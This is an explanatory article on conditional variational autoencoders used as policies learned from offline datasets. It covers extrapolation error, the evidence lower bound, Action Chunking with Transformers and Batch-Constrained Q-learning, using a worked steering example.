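# Conditional variational autoencoders as policies learned from offline datasets

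## Offline datasets and the conditional variational autoencoder

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) is a pair of neural networks that learns from examples which outputs go with a given input, and can then generate new outputs of the same kind. In robotics and reinforcement learning, the input is a machine's situation, the output is an action it might take, and the examples come from a record of past behaviour. Used alone, a CVAE is a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour. Inside a larger system, it restricts another learner that searches for high reward to actions that the record covers.

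In reinforcement learning, a system at each step is in a state s, such as its position and speed or a camera image. It takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a next state s′. A policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state. The goal is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. A critic Q(s, a) is a learned estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

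Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), sometimes with a safety cost attached to each, whereas in the usual online setting the learner tries actions and observes the results. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, and the learner usually does not know it. It may be a human operator, an older controller, a half-trained network or a mixture of these. The offline setting suits tasks where new data is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, as is normally the case with physical robots.

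The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) divides learning from such records into two branches. Imitation learning copies demonstrations and relies on their coming from an expert. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with states as inputs and actions as targets, and it treats good and bad recorded actions alike. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, and may depart from the recorded behaviour to collect more of them.

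Suppose a vehicle is in a single state, with an obstacle straight ahead, and its only action is a steering value between −1 and 1. In 90% of the records, the vehicle steered near −0.8, onto a slow, safe detour. In the other 10%, it steered near +0.8, onto a faster but unsafe route through a closed lane. It never steered near 0, which would hit the obstacle. A learner that copies the records will mostly take the detour, while one that maximises reward may choose the closed lane if the reward counts only speed. Neither should steer at 0, but the standard way of training a critic can lead a learner to do so.

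### Extrapolation error

A critic learns through the Bellman update. For each recorded transition, the update moves the estimate for the recorded action towards a target made of the reward and the critic's own estimate one step later:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Each record contains s, a, r and s′, but not π(s′), the action that the current policy would take in the next state, and the dataset may contain no example of that action. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this type, uses the action with the highest estimate, so the target becomes r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all actions a′. When actions are continuous, it is impossible to search them all, so a second network, the actor, learns to output actions to which the critic assigns high values. In both cases, the dataset may lack an example of the chosen action.

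*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named this problem extrapolation error, the error that enters a value estimate when the update evaluates the critic at a state and action that the dataset does not cover. For example, suppose that the true values in front of the obstacle are 5 for the detour, 7 for the closed lane and −20 for a collision. The critic has plenty of records near −0.8 and +0.8 and fits those two values well. It has no records at 0, so its output there depends on how the network interpolates. An output of 1 would do no harm, because the maximum over actions would still be 7. But if the output is 9, the maximum selects it, and the state one step earlier receives a target of 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 (with γ = 0.99 and no reward on the way) instead of the 6.93 that the best recorded action would have given. The next round of updates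 carries the error back another step, and the policy derived from this critic drives into the obstacle.

Missing data is the most obvious cause, and Fujimoto and colleagues list two more. When an environment's outcomes are random, the dataset may contain next states in different proportions from the true ones, which biases the target even for recorded actions. Training also samples the dataset uniformly, so the critic fits best where data is dense, which may not be where the current policy acts.

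Maximising over the critic's estimates favours overestimates, even when these errors are not optimistic on average. If ten actions are all truly worth 0 and the critic errs on each independently by +1 or −1 with equal chance, the expected error for each action is zero. But the highest of the ten estimates is +1 unless all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand cases. Online learning partly corrects this bias, because the policy tries the overrated action, receives a lower reward than predicted, and adds a record that lowers the estimate. The bias can even help by encouraging exploration. A fixed dataset gains no such record, so the overestimate stays. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, whose value estimates became unstable or diverged on fixed datasets.

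This can happen even when the dataset contains only optimal behaviour. An appendix gives an example with two states and two actions, where the only reward is 1, for taking action a₁ in state s₀. In the dataset, the agent takes a₁ in s₀ and moves to s₁, then takes a₀ and returns to s₀. An older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, estimates the value of an action in one state from records of the same action in similar states. It computes the values of the two recorded pairs correctly, as 1/(1 − γ²) and γ/(1 − γ²), or 50.25 and 49.75 for γ = 0.99. But each action has only one record, so the method assigns 50.25 to a₁ in both states, even though a₁ earns nothing in s₁. The resulting policy always chooses a₁.

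Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions and no randomness, a policy's value estimate is free of extrapolation error for every reward function if and only if the dataset contains every state-action pair the policy visits. Randomness weakens this result because a single record of an action no longer shows every possible outcome.

Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They suggest optimising as if every state-action pair missing from the dataset had a very low reward. Earlier work had shown that a policy's performance in such a pessimistic model is a lower bound on its performance in the real environment. Zhou et al. also note that during training only actions can fall outside the dataset, because every s′ in the update comes from it. A deployed policy may also reach states outside the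 dataset. Both arguments are reasons to use a model that identifies, for any state, which actions the data contains.

### Why one Gaussian is not enough

A network that outputs a mean action for each state, with Gaussian noise around it, fails in the obstacle example. If we treat the two groups of records as points at −0.8 and +0.8, their mean is 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.64 and their standard deviation is 0.48. The best-fitting Gaussian therefore peaks at −0.64, where there are no records. It puts about 29% of its probability between −0.4 and 0.4, near the obstacle, and nearly 23% below −1, outside the steering range. Its density at 0 is 37 times its density at +0.8, although one record in ten lies at +0.8 and none at 0. If the records were split evenly, the mean would be exactly 0.

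This is a general property of squared-error training. *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (Doersch, 2016) explains that when several different outputs are plausible, a regression model penalised for its distance from the truth does best by predicting something in between. For images the result is a blur, as *Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning* (2018) also notes. The problem is more serious in control, where an averaged steering command may be worse than either of the commands that went into it.

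Doersch's own experiments show a limit to the argument. He meant to show a CVAE completing handwritten digits from one half of each image, but plain regression did nearly as well. The dataset was small enough for the network to memorise, so it behaved much like a lookup of the nearest example. The regression blurred and the CVAE produced definite digits only after he cut the input to a single column of black-and-white pixels, resampled at random each time. A CVAE is worth using where the same input, or inputs too similar to separate, come with different outputs. Datasets pooled from several drivers or controllers are likely to contain many such states.

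One could instead fit a mixture of several Gaussians, but would then have to choose how many to use for every state. The CVAE lets the network learn that structure. In a 2024 survey, Chen and colleagues judge variational autoencoders to be less expressive than normalising flows and diffusion models, two other families of generative model, but to need less computation to run. They also judge them more stable in training than generative adversarial networks.

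### Building the model

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder without the conditioning. The conditional version gives the state to both networks as an extra input. The model assumes that two things happen when an action arises in state s. First, chance picks a code z, the latent, from a fixed distribution called the prior. Then the decoder turns the state and the code into an action. The prior is usually a standard normal distribution, N(0, I): each coordinate of z has mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others. The decoder p(a|s, z) is a Gaussian around the output f(s, z) of a neural network. Averaging over all codes gives the probability that the model assigns to an action:

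p(a|s) = ∫ p(a|s, z) p(z) dz

Each z contributes one Gaussian bump, which the network can place anywhere. The sum of these bumps can have peaks at −0.8 and +0.8 with almost nothing between them.

The CVAE that Sohn and colleagues proposed in 2015 is slightly more general because it also learns the prior, using a third network that takes the condition as input. Offline reinforcement learning commonly uses a fixed N(0, I) prior, which has the advantage that we know in advance where the codes lie.

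Training should raise log p(a|s) for each record, making the recorded actions more probable. But p(a|s) is an integral over the codes z, which is hard to compute. One could estimate it by drawing many codes from the prior and averaging, but most codes decode to something far from the recorded action and contribute almost nothing. With many latent dimensions, this is true of nearly all of them. Training therefore draws z from an encoder q(z|s, a), which takes the state and the recorded action and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension. These define a narrow Gaussian over the codes that could plausibly have produced that action.

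Drawing from the encoder instead of the prior changes the quantity under estimation, and the derivation of the training objective accounts for the change. Let E stand for an average over z drawn from q(z|s, a). Since log p(a|s) does not depend on z, it equals its own average. By Bayes' rule, p(a|s) = p(a, z|s) / p(z|s, a). Substituting this, then multiplying and dividing by q(z|s, a) inside the logarithm, gives

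log p(a|s) = E[log p(a, z|s) − log q(z|s, a)] + E[log q(z|s, a) − log p(z|s, a)]

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the encoder's distribution from the true distribution of codes given the action. A KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two coincide. Dropping it therefore leaves something no larger than log p(a|s). Writing p(a, z|s) as p(a|s, z) p(z) splits what remains into two parts:

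log p(a|s) ≥ E[log p(a|s, z)] − KL(q(z|s, a) ‖ p(z))

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first part, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder recovers the recorded action from the code. The second part penalises encoder outputs that differ from the prior. The gap between the two sides is the divergence dropped in the derivation, so an increase in the ELBO either makes the data more probable under the model or brings the encoder closer to the true distribution of codes.

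For continuous actions the reconstruction term becomes a squared error. If the decoder's Gaussian has variance v in every direction, then log p(a|s, z) is a constant minus ‖a − f(s, z)‖² / 2v. Flipping the sign of the ELBO and multiplying by 2v turns it into a loss to minimise:

‖a − f(s, z)‖² + 2v · KL(q(z|s, a) ‖ N(0, I))

The weight on the KL term thus reflects the assumed decoder noise, as Doersch points out, and setting it low means requiring accurate reconstruction. In practice people set it by hand. Fujimoto and colleagues used 1/(2J), where J is the number of latent dimensions, and made J twice the number of action dimensions. The KL term can be computed without sampling. For a diagonal Gaussian and a standard normal prior, it is half the sum, over the latent dimensions, of μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ².

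Without that term, the model would reconstruct well but generate badly. The encoder could place all detours at z = −50 and all shortcuts at z = +50, making them easy for the decoder to distinguish. But generation draws z from N(0, I), almost always between −3 and 3, where the decoder would have had no training. The penalty pulls the codes into the region that the prior covers, so they have to share it. Doersch also interprets the penalty in terms of information theory, as the amount of information that the code carries about the output. In the obstacle example, an ideal code uses log(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), to mark a detour and log(1/0.1), about 2.30 nats, to mark a shortcut. Encoding rare actions takes more information, and if the penalty's weight is too high, the decoder may stop using the latent at all.

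One obstacle to training remains. The loss depends on the encoder through a random draw, and gradients do not pass through a random draw. Kingma and Welling considered the usual statistical estimator for such cases and rejected it because its variance was too high to be practical. Their alternative, the reparameterisation trick, moves the randomness outside the network. Draw ε from a standard normal distribution and set

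z = μ + σε

The code has the same distribution as before, but for a given ε it is now a smooth function of μ and σ, so ordinary backpropagation can reach the encoder. In experiments, one draw per record was enough when each training step averaged over about 100 records.

In an example training step with one latent dimension, the record is a shortcut with a = 0.8. The encoder outputs μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, and a draw of ε = 0.5 gives z = 1.65. The decoder returns 0.6, a squared error of 0.04. The KL term is ½(2.25 + 0.09 − 1 + 2.41), about 1.87, and with the weight 1/(2J) = ½ it adds 0.94 to the loss. Most of the loss comes from the code's distance from the centre, so the gradient pushes μ towards 0. But if μ moves so far that the decoder outputs −0.8, the squared error jumps to 1.6² = 2.56. Training sets the boundary between the two actions by balancing the two loss terms over all the records.

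### Drawing actions from the prior

After training, generating an action requires only the decoder, which takes a state s and a z drawn from N(0, I) and outputs f(s, z). Implementations such as that of Fujimoto and colleagues use this output directly as the action, without adding the decoder's Gaussian noise. Drawing z again gives another action for the same state.

Doersch describes a perfect decoder for the one-dimensional case. It converts z into its percentile under the normal distribution, then returns the action at the same percentile of the data. In the obstacle example, the leftmost 90% of the recorded actions are detours and the other 10% are shortcuts. The 90th percentile of a standard normal distribution is 1.28, so the decoder sends every z below 1.28 to −0.8 and every z above 1.28 to +0.8. Of a thousand draws from the prior, about 900 give the detour and 100 the shortcut, as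 in the data, and none gives 0.

A trained network need not arrange its latent this way. Infinitely many decoders produce the same distribution of actions, and the ELBO does not single out one of them. A decoder that maps values below −1.28 to the shortcut reproduces the data equally well. So does one that maps the band between −0.126 and 0.126 to the shortcut, since that band also holds 10% of the prior's probability. In that case, the centre of the prior, z = 0, decodes to the rare and unsafe action. With a Gaussian encoder, some layouts are easier to learn than others, but the objective does not require the middle of the latent space to decode to the most common action.

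The idealised decoder also jumps from one action to the other at 1.28. A continuous network cannot do this, so its output has to pass, however steeply, through the unrecorded values between them. Doersch proves that a variational autoencoder can match a one-dimensional distribution exactly in the limit as decoder noise goes to zero, but the proof assumes a smooth density that is positive everywhere, which rules out two clusters with an empty gap between them.

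### Density, support and the most common action

A policy can "stay close to the data" in more than one sense, and methods built on the same CVAE differ on what the policy should match.

On the strictest reading, the policy should match the full distribution, taking each action about as often as the behaviour policy did. Drawing z from the prior and decoding it does this by construction. Other methods allow a limited departure, measured by the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. In the obstacle example, a policy that always takes the detour has a divergence of 0.11, and one that always takes the shortcut has a divergence of 2.30. Under a limit of 0.5, the policy can take the shortcut at most slightly less than half the time, however much better the shortcut is.

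Chen and colleagues give the general solution for constraints of this kind. The best policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by exp(Q/λ), where λ sets the strength of the constraint, and rescales the results to sum to one. With invented values of 5 for the detour and 7 for the shortcut, the share of shortcuts rises from 10% to 45% when λ = 1 and to 86% when λ = ½. An action with probability zero stays at zero whatever value the critic gives it, so in principle the obstacle remains excluded. But a rare action needs a much higher value than the common actions to become likely, and the good actions may be the rare ones if a poor behaviour policy produced most of the data.

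Matching only the support removes that limitation. The support is the set of actions that the behaviour policy takes with non-zero probability in the state, here the actions near −0.8 and +0.8. A policy confined to the support can take the shortcut in any proportion, from never to always. Zhou and colleagues argue for this version because extrapolation error is a reason to avoid unrecorded actions, but not to copy how often each recorded action occurs. A stricter constraint rules out improvements that the data would allow and, at the extreme, reduces reinforcement learning to behavioural cloning.

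Support is harder to determine than density. A finite dataset may miss an action that the behaviour policy takes once in ten thousand times, while a decoder with Gaussian noise gives every action some positive density, including the collision, so the learned model's support is technically the whole action space. Practical definitions therefore need a threshold. As Chen and colleagues describe it, BEAR requires zero probability for any action to which the behaviour policy gives less than some small ε. This makes the constraint depend on density again, though only at the boundary, and a threshold set too high excludes the shortcut along with the noise. A CVAE can only bound the density from below with the ELBO or estimate it from many sampled codes.

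The narrowest target is the most common action in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues start from this target because they expect it to suffer least from extrapolation error, and they present samples from their CVAE as a reasonable approximation to it. The approximation is loose where the data has two clusters. In the obstacle example, the most common action is the detour, but one sample in ten is the shortcut.

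All three targets exclude the collision at 0, but none reflects that the lane is closed. The full distribution includes the shortcut at its recorded rate, and the support includes it with no limit on how often it is used. The most common action is safe here only because most of the recorded drivers were careful. If 90% of them had taken the closed lane, the most common action would be unsafe, and the support would not change.

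## Action Chunking with Transformers: imitation with the latent set to zero

Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) is a method for training a pair of robot arms to do delicate tasks from recordings of a person performing them. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced it together with ALOHA, a set of arms costing less than $20,000 that a person steers by moving a smaller pair by hand. The recordings contain observations and actions but no rewards. ACT trains no critic and uses the decoder of a CVAE as the entire policy.

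### Architecture

The policy receives images from four cameras and the positions of 14 joints, including the grippers, 50 times a second. An action is a set of 14 target positions for those joints. The targets in the dataset are the joint positions of the small arms that the person holds, because the gap between these and the working arms' positions determines how much force the motors apply. The policy predicts a chunk of 100 actions, or two seconds of movement, from one observation.

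During training, the encoder receives the recorded chunk and the current joint positions, but not the camera images, which Zhao and colleagues left out to save training time. The encoder is a transformer, a network that relates each element of a sequence to all the others, and it outputs the mean and variance of the latent. *The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) gives the latent's size as 32 dimensions. The decoder receives a sample of the latent, the joint positions and the images. The training loss is the mean absolute error over the chunk (the L1 loss) plus the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from a standard normal prior, weighted by β = 10. Zhao and colleagues preferred the L1 loss to squared error because it reproduced the movements more precisely.

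The latent z, called the style variable, should capture differences between demonstrations. One person gave all the demonstrations, but the grippers still met at a different point each time they passed a strip of tape from one to the other in mid-air. If z encodes where a handover took place, the decoder can predict the actions for that handover rather than a compromise between all the recorded ones.

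At test time there is no recorded chunk to encode, so ACT discards the encoder and sets z to 0, the mean of the prior. The same observation always produces the same chunk. Fujimoto and colleagues, by contrast, draw many latents and use a critic to choose among the decoded actions.

A robot that executed each chunk in full would ignore its cameras for two seconds at a time and might jerk when a new chunk began. ACT therefore predicts a new chunk at every step. Up to 100 overlapping chunks then contain a prediction for the current moment, and the robot executes their weighted average, with weights

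w_i = exp(−m·i)

where i = 0 is the oldest prediction. Zhao and colleagues call this temporal ensembling. It smooths the motion but slows reactions. With m = 0.01, for example, the newest prediction contributes about 0.6% of the action. After a sudden change in the scene, about 1.2 seconds pass before predictions made since the change carry half the weight.

Fixing the latent suits this averaging. If every prediction used a fresh draw of z, some overlapping chunks in the obstacle example could contain −0.8 and others +0.8, and their average could steer into the obstacle. Even with a fixed latent, averaging does not make the commands physically safe. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) points out that ACT does not explicitly guarantee that commands stay within velocity or acceleration limits.

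### Tasks and success rates

Zhao and colleagues tested ACT on six real tasks and two simulated ones. Each demonstration on the real robot lasted 8 to 14 seconds, so each task's dataset contained 10 to 20 minutes of movement. For the simulated tasks, they collected one dataset from a person and another from a scripted controller. The strongest of four earlier methods was BeT, a transformer that predicts one action at a time.

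| Task | Demonstrations | ACT | BeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ziploc bag | 50 | 88% | 0% |
| Insert a battery into a remote control | 50 | 96% | 0% |
| Open a condiment cup | 50 | 84% | 0% |
| Thread a velcro cable tie | 100 | 20% | 0% |
| Hang tape on a box | 50 | 64% | 0% |
| Put a shoe on a mannequin's foot | 50 | 92% | 0% |
| Pass a cube between arms (simulated, scripted data) | 50 | 86% | 27% |
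| Pass a cube between arms (simulated, human data) | 50 | 50% | 1% |
| Insert a peg into a socket (simulated, scripted data) | 50 | 32% | 3% |
| Insert a peg into a socket (simulated, human data) | 50 | 20% | 0% |

The real-robot figures come from one training run and 25 trials per task, and the simulated figures come from three runs with 50 trials each. The comparison is between whole systems, so we cannot tell from it how much the CVAE contributes and how much the chunks do.

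### Whether the latent matters

To measure the CVAE's effect, Zhao and colleagues trained a version without the encoder, using only the L1 loss. On scripted data, the success rate barely changed. On human data, the average success rate over the two simulated tasks fell from 35.3% to 2%, and they concluded that the CVAE objective was crucial for learning from human demonstrations. Since both versions are deterministic at test time, any benefit must come from the latent's effect on training.

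Kang repeated the experiment in the original code and could not reproduce the drop. Kang first trained for 10,000 steps on a copy of the dataset with compressed images, and the policy without the encoder did better, at 45.2% against 26.0%. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, the policy with the encoder was ahead by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6), so the encoder could still be modestly helpful or harmful. Changing the training length or the rule for choosing which saved network to test could reverse the ranking, but no setting brought the policy without the encoder down to 2%. The published account gives neither the training length nor the number of runs, so the cause of the drop remains unknown. ACT's first author had written in 2023 that the CVAE "might not matter much".

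Kang also found that, at the default KL weight, none of the 32 latent dimensions varied appreciably between chunks. Replacing sampled latents with zeros, or shuffling them between chunks, changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. On the cube task, Kang also trained the decoder with random noise in place of the encoder's output. The success rates were 74.4% with the encoder, 74.2% without it and 74.0% with noise.

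The KL weight β explains much of this. The reconstruction error in Kang's trained models is about 0.09, while each nat of information in the latent adds 10 to the loss, so eliminating the error entirely would offset the penalty for only about 0.009 nats. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the information the latent carries about the action, beyond what the state already determines, is at most a constant divided by β. They conclude that ACT's default weight is likely to produce policies with a single mode (one cluster of actions per state).

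Lowering β is not enough by itself. At β = 0.001 the same calculation would permit 90 nats, but Kang measured about 0.002 on the human demonstrations. To make sure the data held something worth encoding, Kang generated demonstrations in which a coin flip decided between a high and a low handover, and the observation did not show the choice at first. The latent still helped little at β = 0.001. At β = 0.00001 it cut the reconstruction error early in the episode by more than three quarters, yet the policies succeeded less often than ones without an encoder. ACT sets z = 0 at test time, so a decoder that relies on the latent loses that information.

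Other results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. According to Kang, *SAM2Grasp* (2025) found that the encoder helped on grasping tasks with several possible targets. *PAC-ACT* (2026), which continues training ACT with reinforcement learning, reached 96.4% success without the CVAE and 83.1% with it. *Imitation Learning Based on Disentangled Representation Learning of Behavioral Characteristics* (2025) trains the latent to predict labels for the style of movement, so that it carries information a user can act on. Kang's experiments were all in simulation and mostly on ACT's two original tasks. On a different task, pushing an object across a plane, the latent did improve reconstruction at a KL weight of 0.01.

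### Which action z = 0 produces

When the decoder ignores z, the loss alone determines which action it learns. The median of the recorded actions minimises the L1 loss. In the obstacle example, 90% of the records lie at −0.8, so the median is −0.8, with an expected absolute error of 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16. The mean, −0.64, minimises squared error but has an expected absolute error of 0.288. ACT would therefore take the detour every time.

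Using the latent to distinguish the two routes could remove the remaining error of 0.16. But encoding the route takes 0.325 nats on average (0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303), which adds 3.25 to the loss at β = 10. It would lower the total loss only if β were below about 0.49. Even if the latent did encode the route, z = 0 might decode to the rare action.

With z set to 0, the policy therefore always chooses the behaviour found in 90% of the demonstrations. In this example, that is safer than drawing z from the prior, which would send the vehicle into the closed lane one time in ten. If the shares were reversed, the median would be +0.8 and the vehicle would take the closed lane every time. ACT has no reward or cost signal that could lead it to choose the less common behaviour, so its safety depends on which behaviour is most common in the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues recorded only successful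 demonstrations for their simulated tasks, but many offline datasets contain a large share of unsafe behaviour.

Predicting the median is a less reliable way to avoid the collision when there is no clear majority. With the records split evenly, every steering value from −0.8 to +0.8 has the same expected error of 0.8, including the collision at 0. With 51% detours, the detour has an expected error of 0.784 against 0.8 for the collision, a difference that a network could easily fail to learn. Datres and colleagues observed this kind of failure on a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. A deterministic regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. A latent-variable policy with a different penalty on the latent collapsed onto one grasp and succeeded 85% of the time. A policy can therefore do well without reproducing the variety in its data, as long as it commits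 to one of the recorded options.

Few standard benchmarks test this. Datres and colleagues estimated between 1.0 and 1.2 clusters of actions per state in five common simulated datasets, and simple regression remained competitive on them.

Chunks add another difficulty, because minimizing the L1 loss gives the median of each element of the sequence separately. Suppose three drivers each brake for one step, the first at step 1, the second at step 2 and the third at step 3. At every step, at least two of the three are not braking, so the median sequence never brakes.

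### State drift and compounding error

A CVAE models the actions that go with a state but does not restrict the states. If the vehicle steers at −0.75 where the records have −0.8, it ends up slightly closer to the obstacle than any recorded vehicle. The decoder still produces an action there, but it extrapolates from other states, so a larger error may follow. This movement away from the recorded states is called state drift, and the resulting growth in error is called compounding error. ACT uses z = 0 whether or not the state resembles the recorded ones, and it cannot detect the drift.

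In the velcro task, the robot lifted the cable tie in 92% of trials, but grasped its other end in mid-air in only 40% and threaded it in 20%. Zhao and colleagues note that an error of a few millimetres in the first grasp compounds in the second, leaving the tie more than 10 millimetres off at the insertion. They also blame poor visibility, since the tie was black against a dark background.

Action chunking was the main remedy for compounding errors. Without temporal ensembling, average success across the simulated tasks and both kinds of data rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, where the robot hardly reacts to what it observes. Temporal ensembling added 3.3 percentage points. "Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware" attributes the benefit of chunking to a shorter effective task. With chunks of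 100, a 400-step task takes only four decisions, which leaves fewer chances for error.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this explanation and found it insufficient. Let ε be the policy's error on the demonstrator's own states and H the number of steps. They prove that, even in smooth and deterministic systems, a single-step policy's performance loss can grow as 2^H · ε. If a policy predicts accurately over a whole chunk and executes k actions from it, the loss grows at most as (k + 1)^(H/k) · ε. For H = 20, the factor multiplying ε falls from about a million to 1,296 with k = 5 and to 121 with k = 10. These are worst cases, and when commands are absolute positions that the robot reaches almost immediately, as is roughly true of ACT's joint targets, the growth is closer to H² · ε, and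 executing k actions per chunk divides it by k.

The same bound holds for a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step, as a single-step policy does, but bases it on an observation from k steps earlier. This helps because the older observation has had less time to drift from the data. On 90 simulated tasks from the Libero benchmark, single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. All were diffusion models, so the benefit does not depend on a CVAE.

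Delay explains only part of chunking's advantage. On a tool-hanging task, the delayed policy reached 51.6% and the chunked one 75.2%. When Lazzati and colleagues ran the chunked network with a randomly chosen delay at each step, it reached 71.8%. They infer that a chunked network behaves like an ensemble of predictors, each using an observation of a different age. ACT's temporal ensembling computes a new chunk at every step and gives older predictions more weight, which fits the ensemble explanation better than the idea that chunking helps by shortening the task.

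The benefit of chunking also depends on the system being controlled. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks guarantee stable behaviour if the system is stable without feedback, meaning that small disturbances die out uncorrected. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the system may be unstable, no imitation method can rule out exponential growth in error without further interaction with the environment.

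More varied data can help where longer chunks cannot. *Pitfalls* also proves that plain behavioural cloning avoids compounding error if the expert's data is spread out enough, and Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while the expert demonstrates, so that the dataset includes corrections. In the obstacle example, this would mean recording vehicles that stray towards the obstacle and steer back in time. Zhao and colleagues decided against adding noise because it can ruin a demonstration that requires millimetre precision.

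## Batch-Constrained Q-learning: sampling actions and picking the best

Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) brought the CVAE into offline reinforcement learning. Unlike ACT, it has a critic trained on rewards. The decoder generates several candidate actions for a state, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated return. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced BCQ in the same paper that named extrapolation error, after experiments on how a standard algorithm fails offline.

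### DDPG on data it did not collect

The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, and the actor-critic algorithm DDPG. In each one, a first DDPG agent collected data and a second learned from that data without ever acting. The three datasets differed in how the first agent behaved:

- Final buffer: the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions, and the second then learned from the complete record.
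- Concurrent: both agents trained at the same time from the same growing record, but only the first one acted.
- Imitation: the first agent had finished training and supplied a million transitions of expert behaviour.

The second, passive agent did much worse than the first on all three datasets. The concurrent result is the most informative because the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data. They differed in their initial networks and in which one acted. Only the acting agent could try the actions it overestimated and correct its estimates, and its values stayed stable while the passive agent's diverged.

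Better or more varied data did not solve the problem. Value estimates were highly unstable with the final buffer, even though it covered a wide range of states and actions. With expert data they diverged rapidly, because the dataset contained no evidence against any action that the expert avoided. DDPG did learn from 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour on a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, two toy problems small enough for random actions to cover.

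Fujimoto and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar actions from disagreement between critics. They trained ensembles of 4 and 10 critics on the Hopper expert data, along with a policy that chose the actions on which the critics agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions. BCQ instead models the recorded actions directly.

### The algorithm step by step

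BCQ trains four networks together: a CVAE, two critics Q₁ and Q₂, and a perturbation network ξ that makes small adjustments to actions. It also keeps slowly updated copies of the critics and the perturbation network for computing targets.

1. Sample 100 records (s, a, r, s′) from the dataset and update the CVAE on their states and actions.
2. For each next state s′, draw n = 10 latents from the standard normal prior, clip every coordinate to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, and decode them into ten candidate actions.
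3. Add the perturbation network's output to each candidate. This output lies between −Φ and Φ in every action dimension.
4. Score each adjusted candidate with both critics, giving the lower score a weight of λ = 0.75 and the higher one a weight of 0.25.
5. Use the best of the ten combined scores to form the target y, and move both critics' estimates for the recorded pair (s, a) towards it.
6. Update the perturbation network so that its adjustment to a newly decoded action in s raises the estimate of Q₁.

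The target in step 5 is

y = r + γ maxᵢ [λ min(Q₁(s′, aᵢ), Q₂(s′, aᵢ)) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁(s′, aᵢ), Q₂(s′, aᵢ))]

where aᵢ is the i-th adjusted candidate. To act, the trained system again decodes and adjusts ten candidates, and takes the one that Q₁ rates highest. Later implementations often use more candidates at this stage. The defaults in Tianshou's *bcq*, part of an open-source reinforcement learning library, are 10 for computing targets and 100 for acting.

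The latent has twice as many dimensions as the action, so a robot arm with seven action dimensions has a 14-dimensional latent. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu et al., 2021) gives the original value of Φ as 0.05, which is 2.5% of the range for an action scaled from −1 to 1.

The weighted minimum penalises candidates for which the critics' estimates differ. Suppose the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9 for a detour, and 9 and 1 for an unfamiliar action. Both pairs average 5, but the combined scores are 4.95 for the detour and 3 for the unfamiliar action. The penalty fails when both critics overestimate the same action. Estimates of 9 and 8 for the unfamiliar action would combine to 8.25, and the target would use that value. Such shared errors are quite possible because the critics learn from the same records and targets. The penalty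 applies only in training, since actions at run time are chosen using Q₁ alone.

The settings n and Φ move BCQ between imitation and ordinary Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy decodes one latent and takes the resulting action, so the critics have no influence. As n grows and Φ approaches the full range of the action, the policy gets closer to choosing the action with the highest estimated value among all actions. In the obstacle example, Φ = 0.05 lets a candidate at −0.8 move to −0.75 at most. With Φ = 0.8 it could reach 0, and the perturbation network would move it there if the critic overestimated the value of the collision.

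Raising the number of candidates n has a different effect from raising the perturbation limit Φ. With Φ = 0, every candidate comes from decoding a point in the clipped latent range, no matter how many are sampled. The perturbation network can move actions outside the decoder's outputs, and it is trained to increase the critic's value estimates, like the actor in DDPG. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ on the expert data, performance clearly fell and the value estimates became less stable.

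### What clipping the latent removes

Fujimoto and colleagues clip the latent "to limit generalization beyond previously seen actions". In *EMaQ*, Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) explain that this is necessary because, after training, the encoder's codes for the whole dataset usually do not match the prior. Some draws from the prior therefore land where the decoder has had little training. Clipping keeps the draws near the centre of the prior.

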